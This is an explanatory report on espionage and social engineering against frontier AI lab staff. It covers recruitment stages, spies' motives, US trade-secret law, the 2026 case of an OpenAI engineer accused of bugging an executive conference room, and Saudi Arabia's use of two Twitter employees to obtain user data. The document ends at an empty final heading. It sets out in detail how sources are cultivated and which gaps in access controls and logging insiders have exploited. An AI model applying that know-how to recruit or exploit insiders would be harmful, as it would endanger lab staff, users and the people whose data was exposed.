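# Espionage and social engineering aimed at staff of frontier AI labs

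## What AI labs hold and how spies approach their staff

Espionage against frontier AI labs is the secret collection, by foreign governments or competitors, of confidential information from the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of it is done over computer networks without help from anyone inside. The rest depends on people. A foreign service may persuade an employee to help, an applicant may take a job under a false name, an engineer may carry files to their next employer, or someone may type a password into a fake login page. The fake login page is an example of phishing, a form of social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access or information. Anyone who misuses authorised access is an insider, whether or not someone else prompted them to do it.

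The labs expect spies to target their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. In the filing that preceded its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they join. Companies write such filings partly to list everything that might go wrong, so this one is better evidence of what Anthropic worries about than of how often these things happen.

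### What there is to take

A lab's most obvious secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab. They are also the hardest secret to move, because they exist only as very large files. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, so a thief has to transfer the data over a network or carry it out on a drive.

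The important parts of a lab's training methods, by contrast, may fit in a few pages of notes or in one researcher's head. These methods are the unpublished techniques for building a model: which data to use, which settings work, and which expensive ideas failed. A researcher who changes jobs takes them along without copying anything. Source code is stored in files, but a good engineer who has worked on it for a year can rebuild much of it elsewhere.

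Business and government plans (chip purchases, release dates, what a lab is telling officials) are the easiest to leak, because a single spoken sentence can be enough. Labs also hold safety research, which studies whether models are dangerous or misaligned. They publish much of it and hold some back. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that the company had not released and describes how it monitors internal use of its models. Some passages are redacted, and a spy might want those more than the rest.

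A defence against one kind of loss can be useless against another. A limit on outgoing data may stop someone taking the weights, but it won't stop an employee discussing secrets in a bar. The usual defence against leaks through talk and documents is compartmentation, which limits each employee to the information and rooms their work requires. Constantin reports that Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

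### Who wants it

State intelligence services, such as China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), can wait years for a source and often hold power over an employee's relatives in their home country. They may want a model to use, or only to know what a lab is doing for the American government. Rival firms mostly want methods, and they can get some of them lawfully by hiring the people who know them. Employees acting for themselves want a better job, a company of their own, money or revenge.

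These can be hard to tell apart in practice. An engineer may copy files with no buyer in mind and find a state-backed one later. A rival firm may answer to a government. Sophistication is also no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). That report covers people who misuse Anthropic's model Claude for hacking, not spying on staff.

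### The steps of recruitment

Recruitment is how an intelligence service persuades a person with access to work for it. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, divides it into six steps: spotting someone who might have the information, assessing their access and motives, developing a relationship, recruiting them, training and handling them, and passing them to another officer or ending contact.

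In an invented example, Ines works on training infrastructure at a lab. A man who calls himself a consultant notices her conference talk (spotting). Over coffee, he learns that she has real access, feels passed over for promotion and is paying for her father's care (assessing). He offers her a good fee for a short, easy note on public trends in AI hardware. A few months later he asks for something internal but dull, such as a list of who works on which team (developing). When he asks for a design document, she realizes he is a spy, but she has already taken his money and broken a rule (recruiting). From then on he sets tasks, pays her and tells her how to avoid notice (handling).

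Most of this looks like ordinary professional life, which is why it works. Burkett explains the small steps with findings from social psychology that people feel they must return favours and that, once they have agreed to something minor, they like to stay consistent with it. He gives the internal telephone directory as the classic first request. A lab can therefore interrupt the process most easily at the start, while the employee can still report an odd contact without confessing to anything.

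Burkett describes American practice, but a case of spying for China that ended in convictions followed a similar course. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a contact in the Chinese government, paid a retired Air Force officer named James Fondren between $800 and $1,500 apiece for opinion papers, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong. Fondren later went back to work for the US government, and his papers began to include secret information. Kuo convinced another source, a Pentagon weapons analyst, that the material was going to Taiwan.

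Cultivating a source this way has always taken a lot of an officer's time. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from SCSP, an American think tank that wants US intelligence to use more AI, argues that AI could run hundreds of these early conversations at once and leave the delicate later stages to humans. If so, other countries' services could presumably do the same, and a service that can run hundreds of conversations at once has less reason to approach only senior staff.

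### Why people agree

The CIA traditionally sums up the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. The best public figures come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's centre for research on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans and groups them by the year they began spying. Herbig uses "divided loyalties" for a commitment to another country or cause, which includes ideology, and "ingratiation" for the wish to please or help someone. The first three columns of figures count each person once, by sole or primary motive. The last column counts everyone in the recent group who had the motive at all.

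| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 (68 people) | Main motive, 1980–1989 (74 people) | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Present at any strength, 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

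Money is the most common motive in every period, though since 1990 only barely. It was a motive for 55% of the recent group. (Herbig's summary gives 28%, but that is money's share of the 134 motives the coders counted.) Yet 68% of the recent group received no payment.

Coercion is rarer than in films. One reason, according to Burkett, is that people forced into spying tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. CIA training actively discourages the method. I would be cautious about applying this to AI labs, though.

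 Herbig studied American citizens, and labs also employ foreign nationals whose families may live within reach of the state that is asking.

The coding also has limits, because several coders assigned motives over the years from press accounts and books, without interviews. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. Spies who are caught often describe their motives in a flattering light, and motives can also change over time. Burkett retells the case of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to sell some names once, for $50,000. His Soviet handler talked only about Ames's safety, and asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who might betray him. Ames wrote out a list of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

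The physicist Theodore Hall acted more purely from ideology. He joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos at 18 and worked on the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, on leave in New York for his nineteenth birthday, he went to the offices of a Soviet trading company and got the name of a writer, Sergey Kurnakov, who turned out to work for Soviet intelligence. Hall gave Kurnakov a report on Los Alamos and later passed on a detailed description of the bomb. He told CNN in 1998 that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly, which he thought could turn one nation into a menace.

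Hall volunteered, so training staff to report strange approaches would not have caught him. An AI researcher who believes that no single company or country should control the strongest models could reason much as he did. Volunteers are also common. Of the 66 people in Herbig's recent group whose route into espionage is known, 39 volunteered and friends or relatives recruited 11. A foreign intelligence service recruited the other 16, about a quarter, which is the route textbooks describe.

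### Two offences

American prosecutors have two main charges for stolen company secrets. Section 1831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, covers anyone who knowingly steals, copies, sends or receives a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, or an agent or "instrumentality" of one. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, requires no foreign link, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant the secret to bring economic benefit to someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) notes that attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as the completed crimes.

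A foreign instrumentality can be an ordinary-looking company if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. That link is often hard to prove, so a conviction only for trade-secret theft does not rule out state involvement.

The U.S. Code's definition of a trade secret covers methods and code, "whether tangible or intangible", but only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and the information has economic value because others do not know it. Careless security could therefore weaken a lab's trade-secret claim. Safety research may fit the definition poorly, since a finding about how a model evades its monitors could be very useful to a spy but have little commercial value.

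Secrets that employees carry in memory are even harder to protect by law. In a civil suit, a court can order a former employee not to disclose a secret, but it cannot forbid them to take a new job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

### Where the public record comes from

Outsiders learn about espionage against AI labs from prosecutions, company disclosures, security firms' reports and leaks to the press. Court cases give the firmest facts, but only after a verdict or guilty plea, since an indictment is only an allegation. Companies choose what to disclose with customers and investors in mind. Security firms often know a lot, but they sell protection against the threat they describe. Leaks can reveal what a company would rather hide, but they usually come from someone readers cannot identify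 or question.

All four omit operations that nobody detected, and they may also omit some that were detected. American codebreakers found Hall's name in a Soviet cable in January 1950, and the FBI questioned him the next year, but nobody charged him. The cable was the only evidence, and using it in court would have revealed to Moscow that the Americans could read its messages. The public learned of the case in 1995. Anyone counting the Los Alamos spies from published cases in 1960 would have missed one of the most important.

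Herbig acknowledges that her 209 people are only the known spies. Missing the undetected ones can distort trends as well as totals. She finds it heartening that only 18% of those who began after 1990 spied for five years or more, against 37% of those who began before 1980. But someone who started in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in her data, while a spy from the 1970s had had four decades to be discovered. Some of the improvement may be real, but part of it is probably due to long-running cases that had not surfaced yet.

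The same problem makes it impossible to estimate how often spies succeed at AI labs. Ten known cases would imply about twenty operations if labs and investigators catch half of them, but about five hundred if they catch one in fifty. The public record doesn't show which detection rate is closer to the truth, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many employees have turned down an approach.

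## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room, 2026

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that the company's executives used. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried. Prosecutors have raised the possibility that he meant to help a foreign government, but they have charged him only with intercepting oral communications, not with spying or stealing trade secrets.

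### The case so far

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen. His lawyers told the court that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and Berkeley, and became a permanent resident in 2020, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He worked at Meta and other American technology companies before he joined OpenAI in July 2025.

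OpenAI staff found the recorder behind a television on 30 September 2026. They concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release based on the criminal complaint. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI fired him at about the same time, after the arrest according to the Associated Press, and just before it according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting.

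Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up half, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

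The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date for that request. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January 2027.

### What the complaint alleges

A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account of the evidence. It has to show probable cause for an arrest, which is far less than a jury needs to convict.

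Well before the recorder turned up, between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, including where the leadership met, where outside partners usually came for meetings, and what was scheduled in a particular room that day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) takes these details from the prosecutors' release and the BBC. From 24 to 30 September, someone used an AI chatbot account linked to his wife, who is not accused of anything, to ask for help with building and hiding a recorder. Investigators connect the account to Alfozan because it shared several identifiers with his own.

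The conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed, and nobody has produced footage of the installation. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, though he was not authorized to use it, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. After discovering the recorder, OpenAI removed it and put a camera in the room. On 5 October, the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television, where the recorder had been. KQED's photo caption wrongly describes this footage as showing him planting the device. If the complaint is accurate, the footage suggests he knew something had been there.

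Prosecutors say he left a bag unattended in another room the same day. OpenAI security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. This may be the strongest evidence in the complaint, because it links a recorder to him without relying on inferences from where he walked.

The charge covers "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech, so prosecutors don't have to show that the recorder captured anything valuable, or that anyone abroad wanted it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

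### What prosecutors added later

Most public information about the case's links to Saudi Arabia comes from a memo prosecutors filed on 18 October. The memo argued that Alfozan would flee if released, so prosecutors had reason to stress every foreign tie. The judge did not have to decide whether any of those ties involved spying.

According to the memo, Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors do not name, who repeatedly tried to hire him for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. The royal also asked when he would leave OpenAI, and he replied that he would wait until his stock vested. ABC News's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds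 say* (2026) also describes a note titled "Riyadh tasks", which Alfozan last edited on 13 September. It listed errands such as finding a flat, finding his wife a job and getting his baby son a Saudi passport.

Prosecutors say the Saudi government bought one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son after his arrest and that, when that flight fell through, a Saudi military official booked them on another. The wife and son left the day after the arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover Alfozan's bond, whatever the amount. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Tse asked at the October hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

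In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets". Focal News's *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports, citing the motion to revoke his release, that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government. Some recordings came with AI-generated transcripts, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content.

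A recorder installed on about 28 September cannot have captured meetings from earlier in the month. If prosecutors are right about the files, some other means of recording was in use for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

### What the defence answers

Alfozan's lawyers have contested the prosecutors' account on several points, mostly at the October hearing or in filings before it.

| Prosecutors' point | Defence answer |
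|---|---|
| He had no authority to enter the room. | It was an open room where anybody could work. |
| He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. | The family planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there. He usually bought one-way tickets because work sometimes called him back early. He bought these more than two weeks before the alleged installation. |
| A Saudi military official booked his wife's flight out. | The official is her sister's husband and was acting privately. She had to leave to renew a student visa and planned to return. |
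| Investigators found parts for recording devices at his home. | They were for home-monitoring projects, including a smarter litter box for the cat. |
| He has the money and the foreign support to disappear. | He was about to become an American citizen, with an interview due in November, and offered nearly everything he owned, about $1 million, as security. |

The family tie looks well supported, since lawyers on both sides agree that the brother-in-law, who works for the Saudi navy, booked the flight she took. It doesn't explain the tickets that the Saudi government allegedly bought first, or the consulate's open-ended offer. But a government may help a citizen in a foreign jail even if that citizen has never done anything for it.

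The tickets were bought two weeks before the alleged installation. That timing would help the defence more if the alleged conduct had begun on 28 September, but the questions about meeting rooms allegedly began on 17 August, and prosecutors date the recordings to the whole of September.

The argument that the room was open could matter beyond this trial. If any employee could sit in the room where executives discussed unpublished research, a later trade-secret charge would be harder to prove, because careless security weakens such a claim.

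In November a new lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release Alfozan. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that he was assuming their investigation was over. The reported admission and the prosecutors' claim about the audio files could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Recording a meeting about a trade secret is not enough to establish trade-secret theft, because prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit.

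Tse sided with the defence on release. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." The new bond probably also influenced him. In October he had objected that Saudi Arabia might pay for Alfozan to disappear, and had asked that people close to Alfozan risk their own assets. He ruled only on whether the present charge justified jail before trial, and did not decide whether Alfozan had spied.

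### What nobody has established

The largest gap is the motive, which prosecutors leave open. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they wrote in the October memo that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm, so a commercial motive and a Saudi connection could easily go together.

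Nobody has shown that he gave anyone a recording, or that the royal or any official asked for one or knew of the recordings. The contents of the recorder found on 30 September were encrypted, and in October investigators did not know what, if anything, it had captured. Senior officials nevertheless described the arrest as a national security matter, and FBI director Kash Patel spoke of it in terms of counterintelligence. They may be right, and prosecutors have said that more serious charges could follow. So far the charges differ sharply from those in the earlier Saudi recruitment of Twitter staff, where FBI agent Letitia Wu, in *Criminal Complaint*, accused the defendants of acting as agents of a foreign government.

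### Why anyone would record executives

Tucker reports that OpenAI said in October it had seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is good news if accurate, but a hidden recorder collects conversations, which the statement does not mention. OpenAI also made the statement more than a month before prosecutors described the files on Alfozan's computer.

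Executives' conversations are valuable to a spy in themselves. Prosecutors say that meetings in this room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans, technical progress, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. Much of that also exists in documents, but a spy who stole them would have to pick out what still matters. In a leadership meeting, people skip the background and argue about which result to believe, which project is in trouble and what to do next.

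A rival or a chip supplier can benefit from overhearing a lab's executives without understanding any code. If an executive remarks that an expensive new training method has failed and that the next model will be two months late, a rival can drop the same idea before spending money on it and time its own release to fill the gap. A chip supplier would learn how badly the lab needs its next delivery.

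Recording speech also bypasses most of a lab's technical security, because access permissions, download logs and limits on outgoing data cover only files and accounts. Unlike a human source, a microphone doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk. Government officials and business partners met OpenAI's leaders in this room, so a recording could expose visitors who had no control over the room's security.

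Bugging a room has traditionally taken a lot of labour, because somebody has to listen to hours of irrelevant talk. AI transcription removes most of that work. If the allegation about sorted transcripts is true, one person could turn a month of meetings into a searchable archive, which once took a team of listeners.

Recorded conversations have limited value to a thief. Talk about release dates is outdated within months, and a competitor with weak engineers might get little use from a conversation about a training method without the code.

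### A job offer from abroad

If the royal's messages are as prosecutors describe them, a prominent person told a talented compatriot that their country was building something big and needed him more than America did, and asked when he could start. Any ambitious national AI programme would recruit this way. Saudi royals also hold positions in business and investment, so knowing one is not the same as knowing an intelligence officer.

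But an intelligence service would begin in much the same way. A job offer is an excellent excuse for the early steps of recruitment that Burkett describes, including flattery, questions about current work and interest in salary and family. An interviewer can ask about a candidate's biggest technical achievement, and the candidate may give away a secret to impress them.

An employer recruiting an engineer wants him to leave his current job and join, while an intelligence service usually wants its source to stay where the secrets are. The royal's messages look more like hiring, since the royal kept asking when Alfozan would leave, and Alfozan wanted to stay for his stock. This evidence is far from decisive, because a state could want a few months of information first and the engineer afterwards.

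It also misses a third possibility, that the offer is genuine and the employee spies on his own initiative. An engineer who expects to help run a national AI programme has an obvious reason to find out what OpenAI's leaders think before he arrives, even if nobody has asked him to. The prosecutors' phrase about enhancing "his own business prospects" would cover this. Warnings about suspicious recruiters would not help, because the recruiter would have done nothing suspicious.

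Labs could require staff to report any prospective employer who asks for internal information, offers money before they have left, or wants the contact kept secret. Prosecutors have not publicly accused the royal of doing any of these. A broader rule covering every job offer from abroad seems less workable. Labs would mostly hear about ordinary job hunting or, more likely, not hear about it, since few people tell their employer they are thinking of leaving. Engineers born abroad would also come under more suspicion simply because their home countries want them back.

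### How OpenAI's defences worked

OpenAI has not published what checks it made, so it is hard to say that vetting failed. On paper Alfozan was an easy hire, with permanent residence, two famous universities and years at large American companies. The conduct alleged against him began about 13 months after he joined, so a background check at hiring could not have found it. A rule that employees declare outside business roles might have revealed his position at the Saudi investment firm. It is not public whether he declared it, and holding such a position is not evidence of wrongdoing.

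Access to the room is a clearer weakness. Whichever side is right about the rules, someone managed to leave a recorder there. Either a restriction failed to keep that person out, or OpenAI was holding its most sensitive conversations in a shared workspace. Calendars are a related problem, because a workplace tool that can search everyone's calendar is far more useful to a spy than the telephone directory in Burkett's account. Nobody seems to have intervened during the alleged month of questions about calendars and where the leadership met. Most of those questions would look innocent one at a time, so a lab would do better to hide executives' calendars than to hope that somebody notices a pattern.

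OpenAI staff found the recorder soon after it was installed, if the installation date is right. The company has not explained whether they found it during a routine sweep or by chance, and it deserves much more credit if it was a sweep. The alleged recordings from earlier in September count against the company in either case.

The cameras helped identify a suspect but didn't stop the recorder from being planted. The September footage became interesting only after someone found the recorder in the conference room, because until then an engineer walking past looked like any other. Putting a camera in the room after removing the device was clever, since whoever had planted it might come back to check, and other labs could do the same cheaply. A permanent camera in a room where executives meet is less attractive, because it creates new recordings that someone could steal.

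OpenAI also said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. The company has an interest in advertising what its models can do, and it has not described how much the models contributed.

The cooperation with the FBI probably went best. OpenAI referred the matter to the bureau, and agents arrested Alfozan nine days after the discovery and three days before the flight. If the company had confronted him as soon as it suspected him, he could have left early, and there would have been no footage from 5 October. Waiting was also risky, because Alfozan, whom prosecutors now accuse of bugging the office, was still walking around it that day, allegedly with another recorder in his bag.

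## Twitter employees who passed user data to Saudi Arabia, 2014–2015

Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah worked for Twitter in San Francisco. Both looked up private details about critics of the Saudi government while in regular contact with an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter questioned him and has never appeared in court to face the charges.

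Most of what is known about Alzabarah comes from a 2019 affidavit by Wu, the FBI agent on the case. The evidence against Abouammo was tested at trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints the trial judge's and appeals court's rulings on it.

### A business relationship

Abouammo, an American citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 as media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped celebrities, journalists and officials use the service, and passed their complaints to the right team. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, and the company wanted to grow there, so keeping prominent Saudis happy was part of his job.

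In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a broadcaster's account. Abouammo handled the request and invited more requests. A month later a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs". Bader Binasaker, who ran bin Salman's charitable foundation and was his right-hand man, visited with the group on 13 June. The same day, Abouammo sent Binasaker his phone number, and Binasaker asked him to get the prince's account verified.

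In November Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, asked to meet Abouammo about their "mutual interest". Afterwards Almutairi posted a photograph of the two of them on Twitter. On 5 December Binasaker met Abouammo in London, gave him a Hublot watch and talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. A week later Abouammo opened the account's private details. He did so on seven days in all, the last on 24 February 2015. That month he also opened the details of a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

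The trial judge valued the watch at about $42,000, which was also Abouammo's highest asking price when he tried to sell it. Abouammo told the FBI it was "plasticky" and worth $500. On 13 February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a ten-day-old Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015 but still forwarded Saudi requests to former colleagues. Binasaker sent another $100,000 in July, after which Abouammo wrote to him, "Need anything from Twitter?" Binasaker sent a third $100,000 on 25 January 2016.

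These events resemble the recruitment steps that Burkett describes, except that nobody needed a cover story. Until the London meeting, every contact was the kind Abouammo was employed to handle, so he would have had nothing to report under a rule about suspicious approaches.

The luxury watch fell under Twitter's rule that staff report any gift worth more than $100. But a colleague who dealt with Russia had accepted concert tickets, gaming equipment and signed sports memorabilia from partners there. The judge rightly considered these trivial compared with the watch and $100,000 transfers. Still, if staff routinely ignore a gift rule for small gifts, nobody will expect them to declare large ones.

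### The engineer who wanted to go home

Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi government scholarship. He was a site reliability engineer, who helped keep the service running. Abouammo knew that Alzabarah was looking for work in Saudi Arabia and introduced him to Binasaker. In February 2015, Almutairi phoned Alzabarah, asked for his CV and took him to dinner. Almutairi again posted a photograph, remarking that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter.

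On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours to meet Binasaker, who was there with the Saudi king's delegation to Camp David. He told his wife that the prince's office had asked him to come. A week later he began accessing user accounts. By Wu's count he had accessed more than 6,000 by 18 November, about 5,500 of them on 14 June. He accessed @mujtahidd on at least nine days. He also accessed at least 33 accounts about which Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests, a lawful channel for cases involving threats to life.

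The best evidence that he passed data on comes from 6 June. Around midday he accessed four users' accounts. That afternoon Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his email. It included a login one of them had made that morning, which Twitter had not given to the Saudi police. The note described another user as "a professional" who normally encrypted his connection but had once signed in without doing so.

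Investigators found less direct evidence against Abouammo. They never recovered his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, and he denied sending any private data. The jury had to infer from the timing of the look-ups, the conversations and the payments that he had sent it.

Wu lists no payments to Alzabarah. In private notes he wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future, and complained that others had taken credit for his work. His father had a "trivial" problem that a phone call to the right person could solve, and he had expected help with it. He also wondered whether he qualified for a reward Saudi Arabia was offering for information about terrorism. One of the accounts he accessed had posted pictures of a bomb, so he may have seen part of this as police work, though that would hardly explain his interest in people who mocked the royal family.

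### Access neither man needed

Abouammo and Alzabarah could both use Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which can indicate where someone is connecting from. Twitter gave the tool to partnerships managers like Abouammo for checking complaints and verification requests. They could only pass those requests on, not decide them, and Abouammo did not need a critic's phone number to do that. Alzabarah had even less reason to have the tool, since his job did not involve individual accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah's access may have been "grandfathered", meaning left over from earlier rules.

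Abouammo's lawyers argued that Profile Viewer displayed contact details whenever anyone opened a profile, so the records could not prove he had looked at those details. He was convicted anyway, but the criticism of the tool is fair. If Profile Viewer had hidden the phone number until an employee typed a reason, each look-up would have been deliberate and had an explanation attached.

Twitter logged every use of Profile Viewer, and prosecutors later relied on those logs. Apparently nobody was reading them in June 2015, when one engineer opened thousands of accounts in a day. Even a simple alert based on the number of accounts an employee opened would have caught that, but it would have missed Abouammo, who looked mostly at one famous account that other employees had opened too.

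Twitter restricted access after December 2015, according to Wu. But Peiter Zatko, its head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of its 10,000 employees could access live systems and user data, and that insider threats were "virtually unmonitored". No court has tested his claims. If they are true, the changes Twitter made after its own spy case did not last.

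### Fifteen hours

The New York Times reported in 2018 that someone had warned Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. The appeals court repeated this without identifying who gave the warning. By then Alzabarah had been accessing users' accounts for months, and Twitter's logs had recorded it.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing user accounts without permission but said he had been curious. He also said he was worried about his job and his visa, which Twitter sponsored. The company suspended him, took his work laptop and escorted him out. He left at 4:29 p.m. and phoned Almutairi a minute later. That evening a friend drove him around while calling Binasaker, who called the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. The consul general phoned Alzabarah just after midnight. At 7 a.m. Alzabarah boarded a plane with his wife and daughter,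 and he resigned by email while flying to Saudi Arabia. Within a month he was working for Binasaker's foundation, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

FBI agents watched part of this happen. They were outside his home by 7:18 that evening, so they either knew about him beforehand or found out within three hours. Nobody stopped him, even during a layover of more than six hours in Los Angeles, and Wu does not explain why. The agents may not yet have had enough evidence to arrest him, since much of the case against him rests on searches of private accounts, and prosecutors filed no charges until 2019. Calling the FBI is of limited use if the suspect learns he is under suspicion before agents have time to get warrants.

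Twitter had good reason to act quickly, because letting Alzabarah keep working could have sent someone to prison. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals court did not say whether either employee had accessed that account.

Twitter could have removed Profile Viewer from all site reliability engineers at once, as a routine permissions cleanup. Alzabarah would then have lost access to the data without learning that anyone suspected him. A small group could have preserved the logs and brought in the FBI, delaying the interview until agents were ready. An employer cannot detain a suspect or take their passport, so it should avoid alerting them before law enforcement is ready to act. OpenAI went to the FBI first in the unrelated Alfozan case,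 which has not yet gone to trial.

Calling the FBI about every odd log entry would be excessive, because employees do look things up out of curiosity and a manager can usually just ask them about it. It would also be hard on foreign staff, who have more to lose from an investigation. But an outside warning combined with access to 5,500 accounts in a day is more than enough reason to call. Waiting also needs a deadline, agreed in advance, in case the investigation stalls or the suspect books a flight.

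### The verdict and the appeals

In October 2018, the FBI learned that the New York Times was about to reveal the investigation, so two agents flew to Seattle, where Abouammo then lived. He told them that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting. He then went upstairs, supposedly to find the invoice, and created one on his computer while the agents waited.

On 9 August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on six counts: acting as a foreign agent without notifying the Attorney General, conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying the invoice. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Judge Edward Chen sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and two of the three payments. Chen called the conspiracy conviction "somewhat of a close call", partly because Abouammo might have introduced Alzabarah to the Saudis simply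 to help him find a job.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because Chen had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the false-invoice charge in Seattle, where Abouammo had falsified the document, instead of in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (11 June 2026). The justices reversed the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. They did not question the jury's finding that he had acted as a Saudi agent.

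The foreign-agent charge could matter to AI labs because it doesn't depend on a trade secret. Prosecutors must show that someone agreed to act under a foreign government's direction and did not notify the Attorney General, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Careless security can defeat a trade-secret case, but Chen held that, for the fraud charge, Twitter's confidential data was its property however badly the company protected it. Either charge might apply to the theft of safety research, which trade-secret law may not cover.

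### How far this carries over to AI labs

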